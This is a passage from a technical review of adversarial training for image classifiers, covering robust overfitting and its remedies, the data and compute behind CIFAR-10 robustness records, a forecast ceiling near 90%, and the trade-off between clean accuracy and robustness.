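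Their experiments distinguish this effect from the effect of perturbation in general. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, by up to 16/255, and trained a network on the fixed results without further attack. This network clearly overfitted, while networks trained on clean images, or on images with random noise as large as 80/255, did not. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) adds evidence that wrong labels matter more under attack. As the share of wrong labels grew, adversarial error rose sharply while clean error rose much more slowly.

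The label noise explanation also implies that test error may eventually fall again, as it does when ordinary networks train for a very long time on noisy labels. Dong, Liu and Shang observed this second fall in a fairly large network after 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network only overfitted, and a small one kept improving.

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose that networks lose features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to separate cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the truck score on a picture of a car. Early in training, such features help more than they hurt. Once the loss is low, a network can reduce it further by relying on features specific to one class, although this makes it less robust on new images.

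To measure the change, they calculated how much each internal feature contributed to each class score on adversarial examples, then added up the positive similarities between classes. The total fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the end of training. They also proved, for a simple three-class linear model, that adversarial training drops shared features once the perturbation budget exceeds a threshold, even though keeping them would improve robust accuracy. But a low total does not by itself indicate overfitting, since ordinary networks have low totals too.

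### Do larger budgets overfit more?

Robust overfitting is weak or absent at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and grows as the budget approaches 8/255. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, it peaked at about 10/255 and then became milder. Wei and colleagues found that robust test accuracy dropped by 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. The drops shrank partly because peak accuracy was also lower at larger budgets; each drop was between 10% and 12% of the peak.

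The label-noise explanation predicts the rise because larger perturbations make images more ambiguous. To explain the fall at larger budgets, it also needs memorization, since a network can't memorize wrong labels if the attack is strong enough to keep fooling it. The shared-feature explanation accounts for both the rise and the fall. At large budgets, networks learn fewer shared features and so have fewer to lose. At 16/255, the similarity total peaked at 17.5 and ended at 8.4, a smaller decline than at 8/255. The sharpness explanation offers no clear prediction about the budget, so sharpness looks more like a symptom than a cause.

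These explanations can all be partly true, because the network may memorize wrong labels, and this may cause the sharpness. Nobody has settled which matters most. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists other explanations, based on the stability of training and on how complex a robust classifier must be.

### Early stopping and weight averaging

Early stopping needs a validation set, because choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy would leak information about the test set. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the attacked images. For a ResNet-18, this checkpoint had 53.1% robust test accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set. Penalties on large weights and common ways of varying the training images, each used alone, did no better than early stopping.

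Early stopping can sacrifice clean accuracy, since robust and clean accuracy often peak at different checkpoints. It also ends training before the network has learned everything useful. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the early-stopped network had only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, w̄, and updates it regularly by

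w̄ ← γw̄ + (1 − γ)w,

where w is the current weights and γ is slightly below 1. The average tends to lie in a flatter region than the current weights. It raises the peak but doesn't stop the decline, because the average eventually follows the deteriorating weights. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) combines it with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, and reports that robust accuracy then kept rising throughout training. On a larger network in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, the same combination still lost 1.5 points under AutoAttack.

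### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) flattens the loss surface directly by attacking the weights as well as the images:

min_w max_{v∈V} (1/n) Σᵢ max_{δᵢ∈S} L(f_{w+v}(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ).

The weight perturbation v is the same for all images. In each layer l, its size is at most a fraction γ of the size of the weights, ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖, with γ typically 0.005. A relative limit makes sense because multiplying one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Each training step works as follows:

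1. Run PGD on the images with the current weights w.
2. Take one gradient step on the weights that raises the loss on the perturbed images, and scale it to the limit. This gives v.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at w + v.
4. Use that gradient to update the original weights w.

Suppose one setting of the weights has a loss of 0.1 that rises to 1.1 under the worst weight perturbation, and another has a loss of 0.3 that rises only to 0.4. The first is better under the standard adversarial training objective, but the second is better under adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which minimizes the loss after the perturbation. Sharpness-aware minimization, a method for ordinary training, similarly minimizes the worst loss on clean images within a small distance of the current weights, and it also estimates the worst case with one gradient step.

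Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) added about 8% to the training time. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04% for PGD training, from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES and from 51.10% to 54.23% for MART. Random weight perturbations did not help, because they had to be far larger to flatten the loss surface, and at that size they interfered with learning.

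In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on robust test error that allows for correlations between weights, and they penalize those correlations during training.

### Softened labels

If robust test accuracy falls because the training targets put full confidence in one class, less confident targets should help. Label smoothing creates such targets by moving a little probability from the correct class to all the others, in the same way for every image. In tests by Dong, Xu and colleagues, it raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.84% to 44.39%.

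Their own method, temporal ensembling, adapts the target to each image. It keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for the image and penalizes the squared distance between that average and the current prediction under attack. Targets become confident for easy images and stay uncertain for hard ones. Final accuracy rose to 49.62%, and the best checkpoint improved from 47.74% to 50.59%.

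Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, take soft labels from another network and combine them with weight averaging. The method in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, called ReBAT, pulls the network's predictions towards those of the averaged network and cuts the learning rate less sharply. That paper gives these AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for the best checkpoint and after 200 epochs:

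| Training method | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, final | WideResNet-34-10, best | WideResNet-34-10, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.51% | 42.31% | 51.94% | 45.87% |
| TRADES | 48.09% | 46.40% | 52.76% | 45.62% |
| Weight averaging | 49.89% | 43.83% | 52.65% | 46.34% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.12% | 49.09% | 52.88% | 50.56% |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 49.82% | 49.37% | 53.59% | 53.55% |
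| AWP | 50.09% | 49.85% | 53.32% | 53.38% |
| ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% | 54.78% | 54.80% |

The remedies show their largest gains in the final columns, where AWP beats PGD by more than 7 points on both networks. For anyone who already uses early stopping, the best checkpoints are the more relevant comparison, and there the gains are 0.7 to 3.6 points. With ReBAT, longer training can even help. The final accuracy of ReBAT combined with CutMix on a ResNet-18 rose from 50.22% after 200 epochs to 51.32% after 500.

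### Why robust teachers can fail

Adversarial distillation trains a student network to match the probabilities of an already robust teacher network on perturbed images. A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) found that a teacher saved at its most robust epoch reduced the student's overfitting, while the same kind of teacher saved at the end of training made it worse. Some strong outside teachers also caused severe overfitting.

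They trace this to training images that the student can't learn robustly. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 networks, using ten random seeds for each of six methods, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified at their most robust epochs. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. A large teacher may classify many of these images confidently, using features that a small student can't represent.

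With two classes, the gradient of the student's loss with respect to its logit is s − t, where s is the student's probability for the correct class and t is the teacher's. If the student detects no useful feature in an image, s = 0.5. If t is also 0.5, the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. If t = 0.99, the gradient is −0.49, and the student can lower its loss only by memorizing noise in that image. Lee and Chung proved that this noise eventually overwhelms the useful features in a two-layer network. Their proof assumes from the start that the student can't detect certain features, so the evidence that real networks behave this way has to come from the experiments. In those experiments, the teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images was a strong indicator of the student's robustness, so it can be used to choose a teacher before training the student.

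The number of unlearnable images can't fully explain robust overfitting. WideResNet-34-10 has less than a third as many as ResNet-18, yet in the table it lost 6.1 points with PGD training, compared with 5.2 for ResNet-18. Larger networks need to memorize fewer images, but they may also memorize them more easily.

### With nearly unlimited data

Many researchers attribute robust overfitting to training sets that are too small, although *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes the cause as still debated. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, severe overfitting disappeared. Robust accuracy still fluctuated by about 4 points between the last epochs, so early stopping remained useful, giving 59.8% compared with an average of 52.9% at the end of training. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial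 Training* (2023) reviews the remedies and reports that additional data eliminates robust overfitting but requires a lot of computation.

Robust overfitting could not occur with unlimited data, because the network would never see the same image twice. Each training batch would be as new to it as the test set, so training and test robustness could not diverge. The wrong labels that Dong, Liu and Shang describe would remain, because only the last term of their bound shrinks as the number of images grows, but the network could not memorize them one by one. Training on millions of generated images comes closer to this limit.

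## What more data, larger models and more compute have bought

Since 2017, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 44% to about 74% under AutoAttack. Much of the gain came from extra training images, most of them generated by other models, and from larger networks trained for longer. This progress has taken a lot of compute, and one influential forecast puts the limit of this approach near 90%.

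### Why robust learning can need more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that classified nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. They suspected that 50,000 training images were too few, and studied the question in a model simple enough to prove results about.

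In their model, an example is a list of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1. The numbers follow a bell-shaped distribution centred at yθ, where θ has length √d and the noise has a standard deviation σ of at most a constant times d^{1/4}. One labelled example x is enough to learn a linear classifier, with weights yx, that has an error rate of at most 1% with high probability.

That classifier is fragile because its weights contain all the noise of the single example. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. New examples then have an average margin of about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so errors are very rare. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 lowers each margin by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 10,200, so the classifier gets about half of all examples wrong. Averaging four training examples halves the noise in the weights.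 The same attack then lowers each margin by only about 5,400, and the error rate under attack stays well below 1%.

In general, for budgets of up to ¼, averaging works once the number of examples n reaches a constant times ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error is close to ½, the same as for a classifier that always gives the same answer. For a fixed budget, robust learning therefore takes roughly √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, but this doesn't predict how many more examples CIFAR-10 needs, because the constants are unknown and photographs don't follow bell curves.

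The gap also depends on the kind of data. In another model of the data, every value is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 erases any perturbation smaller than 1 and needs no extra data. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and at a perturbation budget of 0.1, adding a rounding layer gave almost the best robustness known at the time. Success on MNIST was therefore a poor guide to harder datasets.

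Two theoretical papers from 2026 seem to contradict the √d result. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that in the worst case over all data distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Their bound uses the VC dimension v of a set of classifiers, the size of the largest group of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the set is perfectly robust, a constant times (v + log(1/δ))/e examples are enough to reach a robust error of e with probability 1 − δ, the same bound as for ordinary learning. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently proved this case slightly earlier. The best previous bound grew exponentially with v.

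The results are compatible because one concerns the hardest possible data and the other concerns a particular, easier kind. Linear classifiers on 10,000 inputs have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so the worst-case bound requires far more than 10,000 examples. The bell-shaped data in the example above needed one example for ordinary learning and four for robust learning. An attacker can therefore multiply the number of examples needed for easy data without raising the number needed for the hardest data.

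Idealized adversarial training picks the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training set, and Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that this can fail on new data even when v is 1. The remedy in both 2026 papers is to train many classifiers on random parts of the data and let them vote. Each classifier may have a weak spot near most images, but the weak spots differ, so few perturbations fool the majority. The number of classifiers can be as high as 2^{v+1} − 1, and Montasser proved that for some sets no smaller number is enough, however much data there is. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether such voting would reduce robust overfitting in neural networks.

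### From unlabelled photographs to generated ones

The extra examples don't need human labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 similar photographs from the web, and adversarially trained a network on both sets. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 59.5%. Schmidt and colleagues' model helps explain why this works. In that model, a few labelled examples are enough to train a classifier that is accurate but not robust, and this classifier can then label the many examples needed to train a robust one.

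Images from diffusion models, which generate them by removing noise step by step from a random start, later replaced the web photographs. The leading recipe, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, needs no outside data because its diffusion model learns only from the CIFAR-10 training images. The table shows results that Huang and colleagues collected for different amounts of generated data, and the last row adds the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues. The numbers in names such as WideResNet-28-10 give the network's depth and width. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches (here 2 by 2 pixels) and passes information between every pair of patches.

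| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 with diffusion representations | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |
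| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first million images add 8 points of accuracy, and the next 19 million add 4. Training time also increases down the table, but it can't explain much of the early gain, because doubling the number of epochs from 400 to 800 with 1 million images raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Huang and colleagues also use the diffusion model as a teacher. They feed it a slightly noisy copy of each training image and record its internal activations. The classifier receives the adversarial version of the image, and a small extra network converts the classifier's activations into the same format. An added training term encourages high cosine similarity between these converted activations and the diffusion model's. The diffusion model is needed only during training.

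Without generated images, this raised the WideResNet-34-10's accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. With 20 million images, the gain on a WideResNet-28-10 was only 0.55 points, so the activations and the images seem to provide some of the same information. The teacher's training objective matters too. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a similar network trained to classify noisy images, accuracy with 1 million generated images fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% achieved without a teacher.

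### Network design

The table doesn't isolate the effect of network size, because the larger networks also had more data. The 3.4-point gap between the WideResNet-28-10 and the WideResNet-70-16 reflects both differences. The comparison is fairer at 50 million images, where the vision transformer beats the WideResNet-70-16 with about a third of the parameters.

Theory gives some reason to expect that robust networks must be large. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. According to *Does Order Matter*, Bubeck and Sellke proved that a network needs many more than n·d parameters to fit n noisy training examples with d values each while keeping this constant small. For CIFAR-10, n·d is about 154 million, and the WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because the theorem leaves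 out constants and concerns smoothness, not accuracy on new images. The theorem also assumes a certain kind of data distribution. For arbitrary distributions, the known lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows only as n^{1/d}, which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10 and so excludes almost no networks.

Smaller design choices add a point or two of accuracy. Adversarial training tends to work better with activation functions that, unlike the ReLU, have no kink. One proposed reason is that kinks make it harder to find strong attacks during training. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 with each of six activation functions. Accuracy under Auto-PGD was 47.77% with the ReLU and 49.12% with the smooth GELU, and clean accuracy was also 1 point higher with the GELU. But the ELU, which has no kink either, scored 46.65% under Auto-PGD, so smoothness alone doesn't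 guarantee a gain.

A standard vision transformer turns each image patch into a list of numbers in a single step. A convolutional stem replaces that step with several layers of small, overlapping filters. Peng and colleagues recommended such stems in *Robust Principles* (2023), along with smooth activations, a suitable ratio of depth to width, and blocks that reweight a layer's channels. Their modified WideResNet-70-16 scored 71.07% on CIFAR-10, 0.4 points above the original.

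A network's architecture can also guarantee a limit on its Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review networks whose constant is known to be at most L. If the highest logit exceeds the next by m, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below m/(L√2) can change the prediction. With L = 1 and m = 0.8, that radius is 0.57, slightly more than the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 0.5. This approach suits transformers poorly because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

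### ImageNet and CLIP

Work on ImageNet usually starts from networks already trained in the ordinary way. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein combined this with heavy image augmentation and convolutional stems. Their largest ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, reached 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Swin-L, a large transformer that another group trained the same year, reached 59.56%.

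Generated images help here too. Huang and colleagues added 4 million of them to the training set of a medium-sized ConvNeXt, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.40% to 54.34%. Adding their diffusion representations raised it to 56.42%. The gain from the representations was almost as large with generated images as without them, unlike on CIFAR-10.

AdvXL, a 2024 project, went much further in scale, training vision transformers with up to about a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images. To reduce the compute needed, most of the training used small images and weak attacks, and only a short final stage used full-sized images and stronger attacks. The largest model reached about 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, more than 11 points above the previous record. Data, model size and the use of captions all changed at once, so their separate contributions are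 unclear, but the result shows that earlier ImageNet figures were far below what was achievable.

AdvXL matches images with text in the manner of CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and captions to comparable lists of numbers, called embeddings. Many models that answer questions about pictures use CLIP's image network as their input stage, so making it robust can protect all of them. In 2022, Mao and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned it on labelled images so that a perturbed image still matched the text for its class. *Robust CLIP* (2024), by Schlarmann and colleagues, needs no labels. For each image x, it minimizes

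max_{‖δ‖∞≤ε} ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂²,

where φ₀ is the original image network and φ is the copy being trained. Perturbed images should thus keep the embedding that the original network gave their clean versions. Because clean embeddings barely move either, developers can put the new network into an existing model without retraining the rest.

### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

To measure the effects of scale, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The FID ranged from 1.65 for the best setting to 35.54 for the worst. With rare exceptions, they used each image only once in training each network,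 so that their fit to the results would show the value of new images rather than repetition.

Their main formula for the test loss of a network with N parameters trained on D images can be written as

L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ/D^β + E(1 + FID)^η.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that remains however large both become. The formula puts this floor at 0.56 for a real generator with an FID of 1.76, and at 0.48 for a hypothetical one with an FID of zero.

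Training takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations, compared with about 6·N·D for an ordinary language model, where D counts words or parts of words. Together, this operation count and the formula imply that the best network size grows as the 0.48th power of compute and the best dataset size as the 0.52nd power. With 100 times the compute, the best network is therefore about 9 times as large and the best dataset has about 11 times as many images.

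By this standard, the previous record holder, the WideResNet-70-16 in the table, was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters, less than a third the size, on more images. It reached 71.59%, 0.9 points higher. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%. Their largest run used more than 10²¹ operations and produced the 73.71% in the table. Its 500 million training samples included repeats and original CIFAR-10 photographs as well as the 300 million unique generated images.

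They extrapolate the formula to perfect data and predict that accuracy levels off near 90%. Even getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their largest run used. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the kind available in 2024.

### How firm is the ceiling?

To find out why accuracy might stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked images, and the team members then classified the clean versions. Assuming humans would get the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set was 90.46%. GPT-4's was 85.31%.

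Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four human raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In some, the object had become unrecognizable. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the humans agreed on the same wrong class because the attack had, for example, turned a picture of one animal into a fairly convincing picture of another. No classifier should be expected to give the original label for such images. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

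This is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, and that 100% is the wrong target, but it is weaker evidence for a ceiling at 90%. The humans averaged about 64% on the attacked images, which Bartoldson and colleagues put 25% below their accuracy on the clean versions. The humans must have misclassified between 11% and 15% of the clean pictures, so roughly a third of their errors were not caused by the attack. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, not people. A different network would have produced different images and a different human score, so the agreement between the human score and the forecast may be partly luck.

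The runs behind the fit used at most about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the forecast extrapolates almost ten orders of magnitude beyond them, to a quality of data that nobody has produced. Whether the loss has a floor depends on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, which has no floor, and for the generator with an FID of 1.76 it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations. The two formulas with a floor put the lowest possible loss on that data at 0.55 or 0.56. The existing runs are too small to distinguish between these predictions.

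The forecast also holds the method fixed. All its networks are WideResNets trained with TRADES and a ten-step attack, and a better method would shift the curve. The diffusion representations did so on a small scale by raising accuracy with the same network and images. Bartoldson and colleagues similarly call for better algorithms and architectures because scaling alone is impractical. Such improvements have plenty of room below any ceiling, since 1,902 of the 2,629 remaining errors, nearly three quarters, were on valid images and are therefore failures of the network.

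### The current record

Amini and colleagues reported a higher figure, 75.28%, by modifying the 73.71% network after training. Their method, MeanSparse, computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network over the training set. Before each activation function, it replaces every value close to the channel's mean with the mean. If a channel has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.2 standard deviations, every value from 0.1 to 0.5 becomes 0.3. Values near the mean carry little information, so replacing them has little effect on clean images, but it stops an attacker from exploiting small shifts in that range. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.05 points. The same change also helped their best starting networks on two other datasets. On CIFAR-100 the score rose by 2.11 points to 44.78%, and on ImageNet it rose by 2.56 points to 62.12%.

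Replacing a range of values with a constant also makes the gradient zero there, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients. They made two checks on a ResNet-18. In the first, MeanSparse raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The second used an adaptive attack designed to avoid changing the values MeanSparse would block. MeanSparse had raised accuracy from 51.56% to 53.89% under an ordinary 50-step PGD attack, and the adaptive attack lowered this to 53.56%, so most of the gain remained.

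The record itself is less secure, because the adaptive attack was run only on the ResNet-18, not on the network that scored 75.28%. The attack also computes gradients through the flat ranges still. A stronger test would ignore the replacement when computing gradients, or build adversarial examples against the unmodified network and transfer them. Until someone runs such tests on the large network, 73.71% is the better-supported figure for what adversarial training has achieved on CIFAR-10, and the extra 1.6 points are provisional.

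### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the slow progress. For each class, they consider the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. They sample from this set by starting with random noise and following the gradient until the probability passes that threshold. They estimate the set's dimension as (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix. This measure counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially.

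For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set of images accepted as one class had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, the dimension was about 10. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the network accepts as a cat a vast range of images, nearly all of which look like noise to people. A set that fills nearly all of image space passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Ordinary training on more data doesn't remove the problem. For the CLIP model tested, the dimension was above 135,000 out of 150,528, and a prompt of random letters gave about the same result as a real description.

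Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't be fully robust until their dimensions fall to the human level. On this view, the best current networks are still far from fully robust, whatever the highest achievable score on the benchmark.

The evidence doesn't establish that high dimension causes the fragility. The sampling method may produce part of the correlation, since the samples start as noise that already varies in all 3,072 directions. A tiny change to the noise is enough to make a fragile network confident, so the samples stay almost as varied as the noise, while a robust network requires larger changes. A high measured dimension may therefore partly reflect fragility itself.

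Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a toy model, where the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. But a perturbation of 8/255 in every value has a squared length of only about 3, so the toy model explains why distances shrink but not why attacks succeed at the usual budget. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have a lower dimension. Training networks that way and checking whether robustness improves would test the claim more directly.

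## What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy, and when perturbations improve it

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. This loss of accuracy matters because most inputs to a deployed system are not attacks, and Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give it in *MixedNUTS* as a reason companies rarely deploy robust classifiers. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. Perturbations can instead raise accuracy on unaltered images if they are small and training uses them for a purpose other than robustness.

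### The measured gap

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, which was possible for 90 of them:

| Dataset and budget | Networks compared | Mean loss of clean accuracy | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points | 2.2 to 15.8 |
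| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 0.8 to 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points | 6.9 to 21.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | −0.4 to 20.5 |

The typical ordinary network in the first row has 96% accuracy, so a loss of 7.9 points roughly triples its errors, from 4 in every 100 images to 12. Only one network in the table, on ImageNet, did better than its ordinary counterpart.

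The study's other 94 matches use related architectures, such as a WideResNet-40-8 in place of a WideResNet-70-16, so averages that include them are less reliable. Some figure captions also contradict the tables. One caption puts every robust CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy, although their mean is 87.49%. Another gives the directly matched CIFAR-10 gaps as 4.8 to 7.8 points, a far narrower range than in the table.

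Bunzel took the accuracies of ordinary networks, often trained with older recipes, from published papers and model collections, while about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data. Both differences probably make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. On the other hand, the averages include weak models from as early as 2018 and none from after 2024. The vision transformer that Huang and colleagues trained in 2026 is still more than 4 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison, which reaches 99.50%.

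Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network at several ℓ∞ budgets, which avoids comparing models trained with different recipes. Clean accuracy was 92.20% with ordinary training, 89.64% at 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. At 8/255, making half of each batch clean raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

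### An argument that the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict even with unlimited data. Their model resembles the one that Balcan and colleagues later simulated, with one strong feature and many weak ones. It has four premises:

1. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. The strong feature equals y with probability p, which is at least ½ and below 1, and −y otherwise.
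3. Each of d weak features follows a bell curve with mean ηy and a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others given the label.
4. The attacker can shift every feature by up to 2η.

Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all of them has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 moves that mean to −0.03y, so the sign is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't flip the sign of the strong feature, which is 1 or −1.

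The theorem covers every possible classifier. Let a be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong feature is right, and b its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. The clean error is then

δ = pa + (1 − p)b.

The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class. An attacked example with a right strong feature therefore looks just like a clean example of the other class with a wrong strong feature. The classifier assigns such examples to the other class with probability 1 − b, so it gets the attacked example right with probability only b. By the same reasoning, it gets an attacked example with a wrong strong feature right with probability a. Robust accuracy is thus at most pb + (1 − p)a. For a given clean error, this is highest when every clean error falls on an example with a wrong strong feature, so that a = 0 and b = δ/(1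 − p). The bound is therefore

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · δ.

With p = 0.95 and a clean error of 1%, robust accuracy is at most 19 × 1% = 19%. With a clean error of 4%, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, which is exactly the limit for a clean error of 5%.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports a similar result for another model with Gaussian data. Except in the model's simplest case, adversarial training with any perturbation budget above zero lowers clean accuracy no matter how much data there is, because the most robust feature weights differ from the most accurate ones.

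These proofs apply to real images only if real images resemble the models they assume. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack of Tsipras and colleagues does not produce proper adversarial examples, because it can change an input's true label. The example above supports this objection. With p = 0.95, a typical attacked input whose strong feature is correct is about 3.5 million times as likely to belong to the other class as to its original one, so even an observer who knew the distribution perfectly would get it wrong.

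Tsipras and colleagues could answer that people judge photographs mainly by strong features, so a photograph can look the same to them even when its weak features change completely. They suggest that some networks outperform people on benchmarks by using these weak features, and that robust training removes this advantage. On that view, matching the labels people would give to attacked images conflicts with using the patterns that best predict labels in clean data.

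### Are real classes too close together?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that images of different classes in four datasets are too far apart for perturbations to make them identical, so overlap between classes does not force a loss of accuracy. Perturbations can make two images identical only if their ℓ∞ distance is at most twice the perturbation limit, or 0.063 at a limit of 8/255. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 0.212 apart, and no test image is closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. Classes in MNIST and a reduced version of ImageNet are also separated by much more than the required distance. The margin is smaller in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the minimum distance is 0.094 after the removal of three faulty examples.

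They then proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations of up to r. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation of up to r leaves it at most r from its own class and at least r from the others, so its own class is still the nearest unless there is an exact tie.

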